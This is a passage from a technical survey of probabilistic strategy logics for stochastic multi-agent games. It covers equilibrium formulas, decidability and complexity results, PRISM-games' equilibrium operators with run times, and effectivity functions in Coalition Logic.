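NE(x,y) = BR_guard(x,y) ∧ BR_intruder(x,y).

This removes both obstacles, because the inequality compares two probabilities directly and x stays the same on both sides. The formula ∃x∃y NE(x,y) means the game has an equilibrium, and ∃x∃y (NE(x,y) ∧ E_guard(x,y) ≥ 0.7) means it has one in which the guard's payoff is at least 0.7. Both formulas are true in this game.

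PSL's payoffs depend only on which goals come true, so it has no term for the expected number of nights the guard holds out. rPATL can express that the guard wants to maximise this number, because it supports rewards that add up along a play. Its later extension with equilibrium operators supports them too.

Some games have several equilibria of different quality. Suppose that Ann and Bob guard the building together against an intruder who tosses a fair coin to choose a door, and that each guard's payoff is the probability of a safe night. If they cover different doors, the night is certainly safe. If both cover the left door, the probability is 0.8, and if both cover the right door, it is 0.6. There are two equilibria in which they cover different doors, with a total payoff of 2. In a third, each guard covers the left door with probability 2/3, and each gets 13/15, for a total of about 1.73.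 The following formula picks out an equilibrium with the greatest total payoff:

NE(x,y) ∧ ∀x′∀y′ (NE(x′,y′) → E_Ann(x′,y′) + E_Bob(x′,y′) ≤ E_Ann(x,y) + E_Bob(x,y)).

If Ann and Bob must follow the same program, we need an x that makes NE(x,x) true. Only the third equilibrium does this, so the requirement lowers their total payoff by about 0.27.

PSL can express many other ideas from game theory with the same building blocks. In a k-resilient equilibrium, for example, no group of up to k agents can gain by deviating together, so the formula uses several deviating strategies instead of one. PSL can also require two events to be independent, with the formula P(ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂) = P(ψ₁) × P(ψ₂).

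The formula ∃x∃y NE(x,y) is not always true. In the hide-or-run game, no strategy of the runner attains the value of 1. Equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game must attain the value, so this game has no equilibrium. It does have an approximate one. If the runner runs with probability 0.01 in every round and the thrower always throws, the runner gets home with probability 0.99. The runner could gain only 0.01 by hiding forever, and the thrower could gain nothing. Adding a constant ε to the right-hand side of each best-response inequality turns NE into a formula for ε-equilibrium.

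PSL can even express in one formula that the runner wins limit-surely, which would take infinitely many PATL formulas:

∀z∀w (P_{z,w}(X home) > 0 → ∃x∀y P_{x,y}(F home) ≥ 1 − P_{z,w}(X home)).

The strategies z and w serve only to produce a number. If z is to run with probability ε and w is to wait, then P_{z,w}(X home) = ε, so the formula covers every ε with 0 < ε ≤ 1. It means that for every such ε, the runner has a strategy for getting home with probability at least 1 − ε.

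### Rational synthesis

Synthesis means constructing a strategy that meets a specification. In its usual form the strategy has to work against every behaviour of the other agents. Rational synthesis asks only that it work when the others pursue their own goals. With the system as agent 1 and goal ψ, the PSL formula is

∃x₁ ∀x₂ … ∀xₙ ((BR₂ ∧ … ∧ BRₙ) → P(ψ) = 1),

where each BRᵢ means that agent i plays a best response to all the other strategies, including x₁. In words, the system has a strategy that achieves ψ with probability 1 in every equilibrium that the others might reach among themselves.

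The game with the valuables shows how much this can add to a worst-case guarantee. Suppose that the guard commits to a strategy first and the intruder then plays a best response. If the guard covers the left door with probability 0.51, the intruder gets 0.392 from the left door and 0.408 from the right, and so tries the right. The night is then safe with probability 1 − 0.4 · 0.51 = 0.796. The formula

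∃x ∀y (BR_intruder(x,y) → P_{x,y}(G¬in) ≥ 0.79)

is therefore true, although the guard can guarantee only 11/15 against an arbitrary intruder.

The formula is false with 0.8 in place of 0.79. The guard would need to cover the left door with probability exactly 1/2, which makes the intruder indifferent between the doors. If the intruder then tries the left door, the probability of a safe night is only 0.6. *Probabilistic Strategy Logic* mentions a variant in which the goal need only hold in some equilibrium. Here this amounts to ∃x∃y (BR_intruder(x,y) ∧ P_{x,y}(G¬in) ≥ 0.8), which is true because it assumes that an indifferent intruder does what suits the guard. The appropriate version depends on whether the designer can rely on the intruder to do so.

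If the other agents have no equilibrium, the condition before the arrow is never true, so the "every equilibrium" version holds whatever the goal is. This happens, for instance, if the others play hide-or-run among themselves. A careful specification also requires x₁ to leave the others at least one equilibrium.

### PATL and Stochastic Game Logic by comparison

PATL's operator is one pattern of PSL. The formula ⟨⟨guard⟩⟩≥0.7 G¬in becomes

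∃x∀y P_{x,y}(G¬in) ≥ 0.7.

For a larger coalition, the pattern has one ∃ for each member and one ∀ for each opponent. The members randomise independently, as in Chen and Lu's definition of PATL, so the pattern gives the two robots at the sliding door the value 1/3. If the system and all strategies are deterministic, every probability is 0 or 1, and PSL reduces to ordinary Strategy Logic.

Stochastic Game Logic (SGL), which Baier and colleagues designed for turn-based games, lies between PATL and PSL. Its operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ fixes strategies for the members of A, and these strategies stay in force in everything that follows unless an inner operator replaces them. One formula can therefore put several conditions on the same strategy. In one of their examples, a banker wants a strategy that earns more than 100,000 dollars within a year with probability at least 0.9. The strategy must also leave the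 banker able at any time to switch to another strategy and have 120,000 dollars available the next day. The first condition uses the carried-over strategy, and the second uses the replacement.

SGL lacks comparisons between two probabilities. This matters less if the payoff of an equilibrium is known. Applied to the original two-door game, an SGL-style formula such as

⟨⟨guard, intruder⟩⟩ (‖intruder‖ P≤4/15(F in) ∧ ‖guard‖ P≥4/15(F in)),

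where ‖a‖ means "for every strategy of a", would express that there is an equilibrium with a break-in probability of 4/15. Each inner operator replaces one agent's strategy and keeps the other's. But the formula works only if its author already knows the number 4/15. In the game where the guard tries to make an arrest, the equilibrium probability is √2 − 1, and SGL allows only rational constants.

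More recently, Gerlach, Löding and Ábrahám (2025), in *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)*, proposed HyperSt², which can also express Nash equilibrium in turn-based games. It is a hyperlogic, meaning that one formula can relate several independent runs of a system. Their introductory example is a strategy that does at least as well as every other strategy of the same agent against each fixed behaviour of the opponent. In PSL, the corresponding formula for the guard is

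∃x∀x′∀y P_{x,y}(G¬in) ≥ P_{x′,y}(G¬in).

It is false in the two-door example, since the best reply is to cover the left door against an intruder who always tries the left, and the right door against one who always tries the right. Unlike PSL, HyperSt² can express a single probability about two runs at once, such as the probability that two separate runs reach the goal at the same moment.

### Turning a formula into a statement about numbers

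With unrestricted strategies, no algorithm can decide whether a PSL formula is true. This holds even for one agent who sees everything and for formulas of the form ∃x.φ, where φ contains only probabilities of F-goals compared with constants. PATL with a single fully informed agent is decidable, so the cause must be that PSL carries the same strategy into nested formulas. Roughly, a nested PSL formula can require some inner probability under x to equal a fixed value at every step of play. Such conditions can force x to encode an unbounded counter in its probabilities, and questions about programs with unbounded counters are undecidable. In PATL, the inner operator would pick a new strategy and so place no condition on x.

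If the agents' memory is unlimited, it is undecidable even whether a game has an equilibrium in deterministic strategies that makes a given temporal formula true with probability 1.

The problem becomes decidable with memoryless strategies, by the same kind of translation into the theory of the reals as for PATL. A strategy variable x becomes a set of real variables r_{x,s,a}, where r_{x,s,a} is the probability that x chooses action a in state s. A term P_β(ψ) becomes a new variable, with equations that make it equal to the probability of ψ.

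In the original two-door game only the state "night" matters, and p and q are enough. The probability of a break-in is

f(p,q) = 0.8q(1 − p) + 0.4p(1 − q) = 0.4p + 0.8q − 1.2pq.

The formula ∃x∃y NE(x,y) becomes this sentence, with all variables between 0 and 1:

*There are p and q such that f(p,q) ≤ f(p′,q) for all p′, and f(p,q′) ≤ f(p,q) for all q′.*

This small case can be solved by hand. For fixed q, f changes with p at the rate 0.4 − 1.2q. If q is below 1/3, the guard's best choice is p = 0, but the intruder's best reply is then q = 1. If q is above 1/3, the guard's best choice is p = 1, but the intruder's best reply is then q = 0. Both replies contradict the assumed value of q, so q = 1/3. For fixed p, f changes with q at the rate 0.8 − 1.2p, and the same reasoning gives p = 2/3. At p = 2/3 and q = 1/3, both rates are zero, so neither side can gain by changing its strategy. The sentence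 is therefore true, and the equilibrium is unique.

For games with many steps, the translation has to account for every case of which unknown numbers are zero, because these zeros determine which states can lead to which others. In the hide-or-run game, for example, home is out of reach if nobody ever runs or throws. For goals that combine temporal operators, the algorithm also builds an automaton that reads a play and determines whether the goal is true of it. The automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the goal.

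### What the bounds mean

The known algorithm for the theory of the reals uses memory that grows exponentially with the number of quantified variables. For PSL with memoryless strategies, the number of variables is polynomial in the size of the system and up to doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Model checking can therefore be done in space exponential in the system and triple-exponential in the formula. Aminof and colleagues prove this upper bound on space but no matching lower bound, although some later papers describe the problem as 3EXPTIME-complete.

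Vanilla PSL, a fragment that takes less space to model-check, requires every temporal operator to come directly after a probability operator. It permits goals such as `F in` but not `XXX¬in`. The memory that model checking needs grows exponentially with the size of the system and the length of the formula, and doubly exponentially with how deeply probability terms are nested inside one another. For any fixed depth the space is exponential, and the formulas above for payoffs, equilibria and rational synthesis have depth 1.

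| Logic | Strategies | Complexity of model checking |
|---|---|---|
| PSL | perfect recall | undecidable |
| PSL | memoryless | space exponential in the system, triple-exponential in the formula |
| Vanilla PSL, fixed nesting depth | memoryless | in EXPSPACE |
| SGL | perfect recall | undecidable |
| SGL | memoryless, deterministic | PSPACE-complete |
| SGL | memoryless, randomised | in EXPSPACE, PSPACE-hard |
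| HyperSt² | memoryless, deterministic | in EXPTIME, PSPACE-hard |

For randomised SGL, Baier and colleagues state the EXPSPACE bound in the table, but the PSL paper finds that their algorithm needs doubly exponential space. The difference probably comes from nested formulas. The translation copies an inner formula once for every state, so each extra level of nesting multiplies the length of the translated formula.

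A plain equilibrium formula needs less than exponential space. If its goals use only F or U, the translated sentence has polynomial length and switches between "there are" and "for all" a fixed number of times, so by Renegar's result polynomial space is enough.

No such saving is possible for vanilla PSL as a whole, because it is at least as hard as the theory of the reals. The proof translates any sentence about real numbers into a PSL formula about a single agent in a system without chance. Every real number equals 1/r₁ − 1/r₂ for some r₁ and r₂ between 0 and 1/2, so a strategy can represent the number by choosing one action with probability r₁ and another with probability r₂. For example, a strategy that chooses them with probabilities 1/3 and 1/6 represents 3 − 6 = −3. A PSL formula can calculate the number from the two probabilities, so "there is a number" becomes "there is a strategy".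 Nobody knows the exact complexity of the theory of the reals, so the exact complexity of vanilla PSL is unknown too. A faster algorithm for either would give a faster algorithm for the other.

The translation is easy to extend. To require a deterministic strategy, one adds the condition that in each state some action has probability 1. To model an agent who cannot tell two states apart, one requires each action to have the same probability in both. *Probabilistic Strategy Logic with Degrees of Observability* (Mu, Motamed and colleagues, 2024) adds a term for how much of an event an agent can detect. Suppose a break-in triggers the alarm with probability 3/4, and a silent break-in looks to the guard like a safe night. The guard's degree of observability for "in" is then 3/4, the probability that the guard can be sure of a break-in, given that one occurs. Model checking with memoryless strategies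 stays in 3EXPSPACE.

### Equilibria among agents without memory

When all strategies are memoryless, the quantifier ∀y′ in the best-response formula also ranges only over memoryless strategies. The restriction thus reduces both the set of strategy profiles that can be equilibria and the set of deviations against which each profile is tested.

Because the formula tests fewer deviations, it can hold for a profile that an agent could improve on by using memory. In the example of the robot in two rooms that look alike, where a wrong button ends the attempt, memoryless PSL counts tossing a coin as the robot's best response, although one bit of memory would raise its chance of success from 1/4 to 1. This problem does not arise if every agent sees the whole state and has a single goal of the form Fφ or φ₁ U φ₂. An agent whose opponents are all memoryless then faces a Markov decision process, in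 which some memoryless strategy does at least as well as any strategy with memory. A profile that passes the memoryless test is therefore still an equilibrium when agents may use memory to deviate.

Restricting players to memoryless strategies also removes equilibria that rely on rewards and threats. Suppose that in the morning Bob can take Ann's lunch, gaining 1 while she loses 1. In the evening each of them goes to the café or to the park without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 3 if they meet at the café, 1 if they meet in the park, and nothing otherwise. With memory, they can play an equilibrium in which they meet at the café if Bob left the lunch alone and in the park if he took it. Bob gets 3 if he leaves the lunch and 1 + 1 = 2 if he takes it, so he leaves it. Without memory, the evening goes the same way whatever happened in the morning, so Bob always gains 1 by taking the lunch.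 The formula "there is an equilibrium in which Bob never takes the lunch" is therefore true with perfect recall and false with memoryless strategies.

A small amount of memory would be enough in both the robot and lunch examples. *Bounded-Memory Strategies in Partial-Information Games* (2024) shows how to write approximate equilibria in strategies with a fixed amount of memory as a formula over the reals. The method is to guess the strategies, compute the resulting Markov chain, and compare it with every deviation by a single player with the same memory limit. The equilibrium may therefore fail if a player can remember more. Gerlach and colleagues likewise prove that HyperSt² is decidable for bounded memory and undecidable without a bound.

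### Formulas that ask only for probability 0 or 1

In 2019, Aminof and colleagues left open whether PSL with unrestricted strategies becomes decidable if formulas can compare probabilities only with 0 and 1. They define this fragment by limiting the terms to 0, 1 and P_β(ψ). Taken literally, the definition allows P_β(ψ) = P_β(¬ψ), which holds exactly when ψ has probability 1/2, so they presumably intended to allow only comparisons with 0 and 1.

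No later paper seems to answer the question directly, but a theorem about tree automata implies that even the narrower fragment is undecidable. A tree automaton takes an infinite binary tree with a letter at every node and labels each node with one of finitely many states, following rules about which states a node's two children may get. Each permitted labelling is a run. A random branch turns left or right at each node by a fair coin toss. In *Alternating Tree Automata with Qualitative Semantics*, Berthon, Fijalkow and colleagues (2020) prove that no algorithm can decide, for every automaton, whether there is a tree such that, in every run on it, a random branch visits a given set of bad states only finitely often with probability 1.

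PSL can ask this question about a system with one agent. At each node the agent can walk on, which leads left or right with probability 1/2 each, or name a letter or a state of the automaton, which ends the walk. Three kinds of strategy are needed:

- Strategy z always walks on. Every node has a positive probability under z, so P_z(Gφ) = 1 means that φ is true at every node.
- Strategy x names a letter at every node. With perfect recall it can name a different one after each history, so x amounts to a tree with letters. At a given node, P_x(X a) = 1 means that the letter there is a.
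- Strategy y names an automaton state at every node, and so amounts to a labelling of the tree.

The formula then means that there are strategies z and x of these kinds such that, for every y that follows the automaton's rules on x, P_z(FG "y names no bad state") = 1. The rules relate each node to the two below it, so expressing them requires only the operator X under z. The formula compares probabilities only with 1. No algorithm exists for the fragment, because it would answer the undecidable question.

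The encoding needs the goal FG ("from some time on, always"), which vanilla PSL does not allow. Vanilla formulas that only compare probabilities with 0 or 1 might still be decidable.

The same obstacle had already appeared in monadic second-order logic on the infinite binary tree, which can quantify over sets of nodes. This logic is decidable, and many decidability results in verification rely on that, but adding a quantifier for "almost all paths" makes it undecidable. Berthon, Filiot and colleagues proved this in *Monadic Second-Order Logic with Path-Measure Quantifier is Undecidable* (2019), and Bojańczyk, Kelmendi and Skrzypczak proved it independently in *MSO+nabla is undecidable* (2019).

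Several nearby problems are decidable. For SGL with memoryless randomised strategies, checking formulas that compare probabilities only with 0 or 1 is PSPACE-complete, because the result depends only on which actions have positive probability, and there are finitely many possibilities. Baier and colleagues left the perfect-recall case open for SGL. The encoding above does not transfer directly, because it compares three strategies of one agent, and in SGL an agent has only one strategy in force at a time. It is undecidable whether some strategy makes a probabilistic automaton accept with probability exactly 0 or 1, but the problem becomes decidable when *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2026) replaces "some strategy" with a probabilistic condition on strategies.

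## Which equilibria can existing software compute?

PSL expresses an equilibrium condition by combining general-purpose operators, but Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues remark in *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) that it came without an implementation. PRISM-games instead extends rPATL with a single operator that stands for a whole equilibrium condition. The operator covers only the kinds of equilibrium that the tool has an algorithm for. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues introduced it for two coalitions in *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2018). *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) extended it to more than two, and the 2022 paper added correlated equilibria and a fairness rule.

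### The equilibrium operator

Suppose that two robots approach a junction and each wants to arrive at its destination on time. A typical formula is

⟨⟨robot₁ : robot₂⟩⟩(NE, SW)max≥1.5 (P[¬late₁ U arrived₁] + P[¬late₂ U arrived₂]).

The colon separates the coalitions, and every agent must belong to exactly one of them. The goals are listed in the same order as the coalitions. NE stands for Nash equilibrium and SW for social welfare, which is the sum of the coalitions' payoffs. The formula is true if the greatest sum achieved by any Nash equilibrium is at least 1.5. With "=?" in place of "≥1.5", the tool computes this greatest sum.

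Replacing NE with CE specifies a correlated equilibrium, which the next example explains. Replacing SW with SF, for social fairness, selects an equilibrium with the smallest gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. (Elsewhere in verification, "fairness" means that a process that is repeatedly able to run eventually does run.) "Min" replaces "max" when the agents want to keep their payoffs small, as with time or energy. The goals must be either all probabilities or all expected rewards.

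The threshold applies only to the sum, so the operator cannot express that each robot arrives on time with probability at least 0.7, which is easy to write in PSL.

The equilibria must also be subgame-perfect, meaning that the strategies form an equilibrium from every state, including states that the agents never reach if they all follow their strategies. This rules out empty threats. For example, a robot might threaten to ram any robot that overtakes it, but if ramming damages both robots, it is not a best response once the first robot has been overtaken.

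### Two robots at a junction

Each robot goes or waits without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the chances that robot 1 and robot 2 arrive on time:

| | Robot 2 goes | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 goes | 0, 0 | 1, 0.5 |
| Robot 1 waits | 0.5, 1 | 0.8, 0.8 |

The total is greatest, at 1.6, when both wait. But this is not an equilibrium, because either robot could raise its chance from 0.8 to 1 by going. In each of the two equilibria without randomising, one robot goes and the other waits, and the total is 1.5.

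In a third equilibrium both robots randomise. When robot 2 goes with probability g, robot 1 arrives on time with probability 1 − g if it goes and 0.5g + 0.8(1 − g) if it waits. These probabilities both equal 5/7 at g = 2/7, so by symmetry the robots are in equilibrium if each goes with probability 2/7. The social welfare rule selects an equilibrium with total 1.5. The fairness rule selects the one in which each robot arrives on time with probability 5/7, although its total is 10/7, about 1.43. This total is lower because both robots go at the same time with probability 4/49, about 8%.

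A correlated equilibrium can avoid these collisions. A device, such as a traffic light, draws a joint action at random from a known distribution and tells each robot its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no robot can gain by disobeying, given what its own instruction reveals about the other's. Suppose the device draws as follows:

| Instructions | Probability |
|---|---|
| robot 1 goes, robot 2 waits | 2/9 |
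| robot 1 waits, robot 2 goes | 2/9 |
| both wait | 5/9 |

A robot told to go knows that the other was told to wait, so it obeys and is certain to arrive on time. A robot told to wait infers that the other was told to go with probability (2/9)/(7/9) = 2/7. At that probability, going and waiting are equally good, so it has no reason to disobey. Each robot arrives on time with probability 2/9 · 1 + 2/9 · 0.5 + 5/9 · 0.8 = 7/9, and the two probabilities sum to 14/9, or about 1.56. No correlated equilibrium has a higher total, because the device could only raise it by telling both robots to wait more often, and then a robot told to wait would go.

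The robots must not see each other's instructions. If both could see that the device had drawn "both wait", each would go. Kwiatkowska and colleagues call the signal public, but in their definition each player receives only its own part, which makes 7/9 possible. With a signal that everybody sees in full, the robots can only switch between Nash equilibria. For example, tossing a coin to decide who goes first gives each robot 0.75.

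| Equilibrium | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, greatest total | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Nash, smallest gap | 5/7 | 5/7 | 1.43 |
| Correlated, greatest total | 7/9 | 7/9 | 1.56 |

The distribution above, the coin toss and the randomised Nash equilibrium all have a gap of zero, although their totals differ, so choosing the smallest gap does not single out one correlated equilibrium here. A fairness rule needs a second criterion to break such ties. The solvers behind PRISM-games accept lower-priority objectives that can provide one.

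A small gap can also mean that everybody does badly. In an example from the 2022 paper, three cars meet at a crossing, and car 2's path crosses those of the other two. A car that gets through has payoff 5, a car that yields has −5, and all three have −10 if they all yield. Crashes carry a penalty of 100 or 1,000. In the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff, cars 1 and 3 go, and the payoffs are 5, −5 and 5. In the one with the smallest gap, all three cars yield nearly every time, and their payoffs lie between −9.3 and −9.9, so every car does worse than car 2 does in the first equilibrium. In a fair correlated equilibrium, a coin toss determines whether car 2 goes or cars 1 and 3 go, which gives each car 0 on average.

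The paper then makes car 2 reckless by changing its payoff in a three-way crash from −1,000 to −4.5. Car 2 now prefers crashing to yielding when the others go, and the best Nash equilibrium lets it through alone, for a total of −5. According to the paper, the best correlated equilibrium still has car 2 yield while the others go. This is nearly but not exactly right, since a device that always gives the same instructions can only produce a Nash equilibrium. The device can make car 2 obey by telling car 1 to yield as well about once in 2,000 times, because car 2 would lose 1,000 by going in that case. If the device also sends car 2 through alone very rarely, car 1 obeys too, and the total is just under 5.

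### Solving one table

For two coalitions, PRISM-games finds the Nash equilibria of a payoff table by requiring each action either to have probability 0 or to be a best response to the other coalition's strategy. An SMT solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying logical constraints, finds one solution. The tool excludes that solution and searches again until no equilibrium is left, then picks the best by the chosen rule. If several have the greatest total payoff, it takes the one that is best for the first coalition in the formula being checked, so at the junction robot 1 goes.

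The search is slow because it must cover every choice of which actions have positive probability. The junction has nine cases, since each robot may go, wait or mix. With sixteen actions per player, there are more than four billion. Some tables also have many equilibria. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that their faster solver took 6,368 seconds on a table with twelve actions per player and 523,251 equilibria.

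With three or more coalitions, the payoff of an action depends on products of the other coalitions' probabilities, so the conditions are no longer linear. The tool then checks each case separately with a nonlinear solver. For this many coalitions, it implements only the social welfare rule for Nash equilibria.

Correlated equilibria are much easier, because the unknowns are the probabilities of the joint actions themselves. At the junction, let a be the probability that only robot 1 goes, b that only robot 2 goes, w that both wait and c that both go. The linear program is to maximise 1.5a + 1.5b + 1.6w subject to

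- 0.5b ≥ 0.2w (robot 1 obeys when told to wait),
- 0.5a ≥ 0.2w (robot 2 obeys when told to wait),
- 0.2a ≥ 0.5c (robot 1 obeys when told to go),
- 0.2b ≥ 0.5c (robot 2 obeys when told to go),
- a + b + w + c = 1, with none of them negative.

The solution is a = b = 2/9, w = 5/9 and c = 0. The program always has one variable for each joint action, so it grows as fast as the table.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues measured how long it took to compute equilibria for single payoff tables on a 2.1 GHz server, with a limit of 30 minutes. For one randomly generated game with three players and four actions each, the best Nash equilibrium took 598.5 seconds and the best correlated equilibrium took 0.08 seconds. For eight players with three actions each, the correlated equilibrium took 22.8 seconds, and the search for a Nash equilibrium did not finish within the limit.

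The fairness rule is slower for correlated equilibria. The paper defines the highest and lowest payoffs with if-then conditions, which its linear solver does not accept, so it uses the SMT solver instead. These conditions seem avoidable, because minimising M − m subject to every payoff being at most M and at least m is an ordinary linear program with the same solution. The long run times for fair correlated equilibria therefore probably come from the implementation rather than the problem itself.

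### From one table to many states

For games with several states, the tool uses value iteration, but stores one number per coalition in each state. In each iteration, it solves every state's payoff table for the chosen kind of equilibrium and stores the resulting payoffs.

This can miss a subgame-perfect equilibrium with a greater total, as happens in the lunch game from the previous section if Ann loses 2 instead of 1 when Bob takes her lunch. The tool solves the evening first. The equilibrium with the greatest total there is the café, worth 3 to each of them, whether or not Bob took the lunch. In the morning Bob therefore expects 3 if he leaves the lunch and 4 if he takes it, so he takes it, and the total is 4 + 1 = 5. The equilibrium with the threat of the park is also subgame-perfect, and its total is 6.

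The tool misses this equilibrium because it maximises the total in each state separately. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-Based Decision Making*, call its equilibria locally optimal for this reason. They also describe a method that finds globally optimal equilibria over a fixed number of steps for agents that perceive their surroundings through neural networks, but it exists only as prototype software. In their example of two aircraft on a possible collision course, the equilibrium strategies reach a safe vertical distance sooner than strategies that treat the other aircraft as an opponent.

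Once a coalition's goal is settled, its payoff no longer depends on what it does. If there are only two coalitions, the tool then computes the best result the other could achieve with the settled coalition's help. This saves time but is optimistic, because it assumes, for example, that a robot that has already arrived will move out of the other's way, though it has no reason to. The shortcut doesn't work with three or more coalitions, because giving one of the others control of the settled coalition's actions would be an unfair advantage. The tool instead records which coalitions have succeeded or failed and keeps solving the full table.

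### What unbounded goals require

For goals without a step limit, the tool requires play to settle every goal with probability 1, whatever strategies the agents use. For P[φ₁ U φ₂], this means that play reaches a state where φ₂ is true or φ₁ is false. For an expected reward collected until φ, it means that play reaches a state where φ is true. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give examples in which the values oscillate forever without this condition. A graph algorithm can check the condition before the computation starts.

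The condition would fail if both robots could wait at the junction forever. Adding a deadline or a battery that runs down would fix this. The hide-or-run game also violates the condition, because the runner can hide forever while the thrower waits.

The condition also affects how one writes goals. F φ stands for ⊤ U φ, and ⊤ is never false, so φ must become true with probability 1 under all strategies. If the condition is taken literally, every goal P[F φ] that the tool accepts therefore has probability 1, and the answer to Parker's example query, ⟨⟨ag₁:ag₂⟩⟩max=?(P[F goal₁] + P[F goal₂]), would always be 2. A goal that can fail needs a step limit or a constraint such as ¬late₁ in the formula at the beginning of this section.

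Even when the condition holds, the result is only approximate, as with ordinary rPATL formulas. The tool applies the same stopping rule to the sum of the values because the individual payoffs may not be unique, as the junction shows. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also define the operator for unbounded goals using ε-equilibria, because they had no proof that exact equilibria always exist.

### Published run times

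The 2022 paper reports run times for whole games on the same server, with 32 GB of memory and a two-hour limit. In the Aloha model, users send packets over a shared channel, and simultaneous packets interfere. In the phone model, each user chooses the strength of a signal that disturbs the others. In the public good game, players invest in a common pot over a few rounds. The investor model includes a random stock market. Times are in seconds, and a dash means the paper's table gives no time.

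| Model | Players | States | Nash, greatest total | Correlated, greatest total | Correlated, smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aloha | 2 | 2,778 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 23.3 |
| Aloha | 3 | 107,799 | – | 80.1 | 114.6 |
| Aloha | 4 | 68,689 | 1,042.9 | 58.8 | – |
| Aloha | 5 | 1,797,742 | – | 4,936.8 | over 2 hours |
| Phones | 2 | 32,812 | 564.5 | 177.9 | – |
| Phones | 3 | 42,156 | – | 147.0 | over 2 hours |
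| Public good | 4 | 391,961 | 71.9 | 35.3 | – |
| Investors | 2 | 71,731 | – | 47.5 | 2,401.9 |
| Investors | 3 | 83,081 | – | 79.3 | 861.2 |

The number of states alone is a poor guide to run time. Computing Nash equilibria takes nearly eight times as long for the two-phone model as for the public good game, although the two-phone model has less than a tenth of the states. Run time also depends on the size of the tables and the number of rounds. The Nash equilibrium computation for the three-investor model did not finish within the limit.

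In the Aloha model, fairness adds little to the total expected wait if the users can coordinate. Under the social welfare rule, they take turns, and the user who goes first has the shortest expected wait. Under the fair correlated equilibrium, a shared signal picks who sends next, and everybody has the same expected wait. The total expected wait differs by less than 2% between the two. In the fair Nash equilibrium for two users, which has no signal, both randomise and sometimes send at the same time, so fairness adds more to the total.

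### Which equilibrium will the agents play?

The equilibrium that makes a formula true need not be the one that the agents play. At the junction, each robot may follow the equilibrium in which it goes first. Both then go, and neither arrives on time, although each has followed a verified strategy. The tie-breaking rule could cause this. If two manufacturers each run PRISM-games with their own robot listed first, each gets the equilibrium in which its own robot goes first.

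This objection matters least when one designer programs all the agents, because the designer can install the strategies that PRISM-games constructs, and no coalition gains by deviating alone. A published protocol can coordinate agents that different parties build. A correlating device can do the same by selecting the joint action, provided that the agents trust it and it can send them private instructions.

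Without such coordination, the selection rules are a weaker answer. Maximising the total gives robot 2 no reason to accept 0.5 when another equilibrium with the same total gives it 1. Kwiatkowska and colleagues propose fairness partly to address this, since very unequal payoffs leave some players with little reason to cooperate. If the robots are identical and cannot communicate, the randomised equilibrium is the most plausible, because it is the only one in which both use the same strategy. A cautious designer can also compute the worst-case guarantee with ordinary rPATL. A robot that always waits arrives on time with probability at least 0.5, whatever the other does, and no strategy guarantees more.

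### Checking all equilibria, and the core

Another approach is to check whether a property holds in every equilibrium. This is part of rational verification, the problem of determining which temporal properties hold if the agents play some equilibrium. *Rational Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Gutierrez, Hammond and colleagues, 2021) considers whether a property holds with probability 1, or with probability above 0, in at least one Nash equilibrium or in all of them. PRISM-games has no operator for "in all equilibria". Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention a tool, EVE, that can check whether a property holds in some or all equilibria, but only for games without chance.

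Using only the categories "probability 1" and "probability above 0" can change which strategies are equilibria. Suppose a robot counts its goal as achieved only if it is certain to arrive on time. Then it is also an equilibrium for both robots to go, because a robot that switches to waiting arrives on time with probability 0.5, which does not count as success. The property "the robots do not both go" therefore holds with probability 1 in some equilibria but not in all. If any positive probability of arriving on time counts as success, every pair of strategies is an equilibrium except the one in which both robots go.

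In return, the problem is decidable, whereas it is undecidable when payoffs are exact probabilities and memory is unlimited. Gutierrez and colleagues prove that the decidable version is 2EXPTIME-complete, no harder than checking a temporal property when only one agent makes choices.

A property that holds in all equilibria can still fail if the agents do not reach one. With the original payoffs, the robots never both go in either of the two equilibria where neither randomises. But they do both go if each follows the equilibrium in which it goes.

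Gutierrez and colleagues also study cooperative games, in which agents can make binding agreements, and use the core as the solution concept. A joint plan is in the core if no coalition can switch to other strategies that make each of its members better off whatever the remaining agents do. With the payoffs of the junction game, the plan in which both robots wait is in the core, although it is not a Nash equilibrium. A robot that goes instead cannot be sure of more than 0.8, because the other may go too, and the two together cannot both get more than 0.8. The randomised Nash equilibrium is not in the core, because the robots could agree to wait and raise their chances from 5/7 to 0.8. Rational verification is 2EXPTIME-complete for the core too.

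## What do these logics share with social choice theory?

Whether a joint plan is in the core depends on what each coalition can enforce. Social choice theory describes this power with an effectivity function, which assigns to each coalition C a collection E(C) of the sets of outcomes that C can force the result to fall within. Moulin and Peleg developed the idea in 1982 in a study of the core, and Abdou and Keiding wrote a book on it in 1991.

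Here is the table for one night at the two doors, with the lock as a third agent, as in the ATL version of the game:

| Coalition | Sets of outcomes it can force |
|---|---|
| nobody, the guard or the intruder | {safe, in} |
| the lock, or any two agents | {safe}, {safe, in} |
| all three | {safe}, {in}, {safe, in} |

The set {safe, in} is in every row because the night always ends in one of these two ways. The guard and the intruder can force {safe} by choosing the same door, but only all three agents together can force a break-in.

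In the table, the coalition commits first and the others reply, which social choice theorists call α-effectivity. Under β-effectivity, the coalition replies to the others, so the guard is effective for {safe} because it can cover whichever door the intruder tries. ATL and PATL both use the α version. By the minimax theorem, the two versions agree in PATL when each side is a single agent, but they differ for the robots without a shared coin, where α gives 1/3 and β gives 1.

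### Coalition Logic

Marc Pauly's *Logic for Social Software* (2001) builds Coalition Logic on effectivity functions. Its one strategic operator, [C]φ, means that coalition C can force φ to be true in the next state. A model assigns each state an effectivity function, which lists the sets of states that each coalition can force the next state to be in. [C]φ is true in a state if the set of all states where φ is true is on C's list there. In ATL, this formula is written ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ, so Coalition Logic is the next-step part of ATL.

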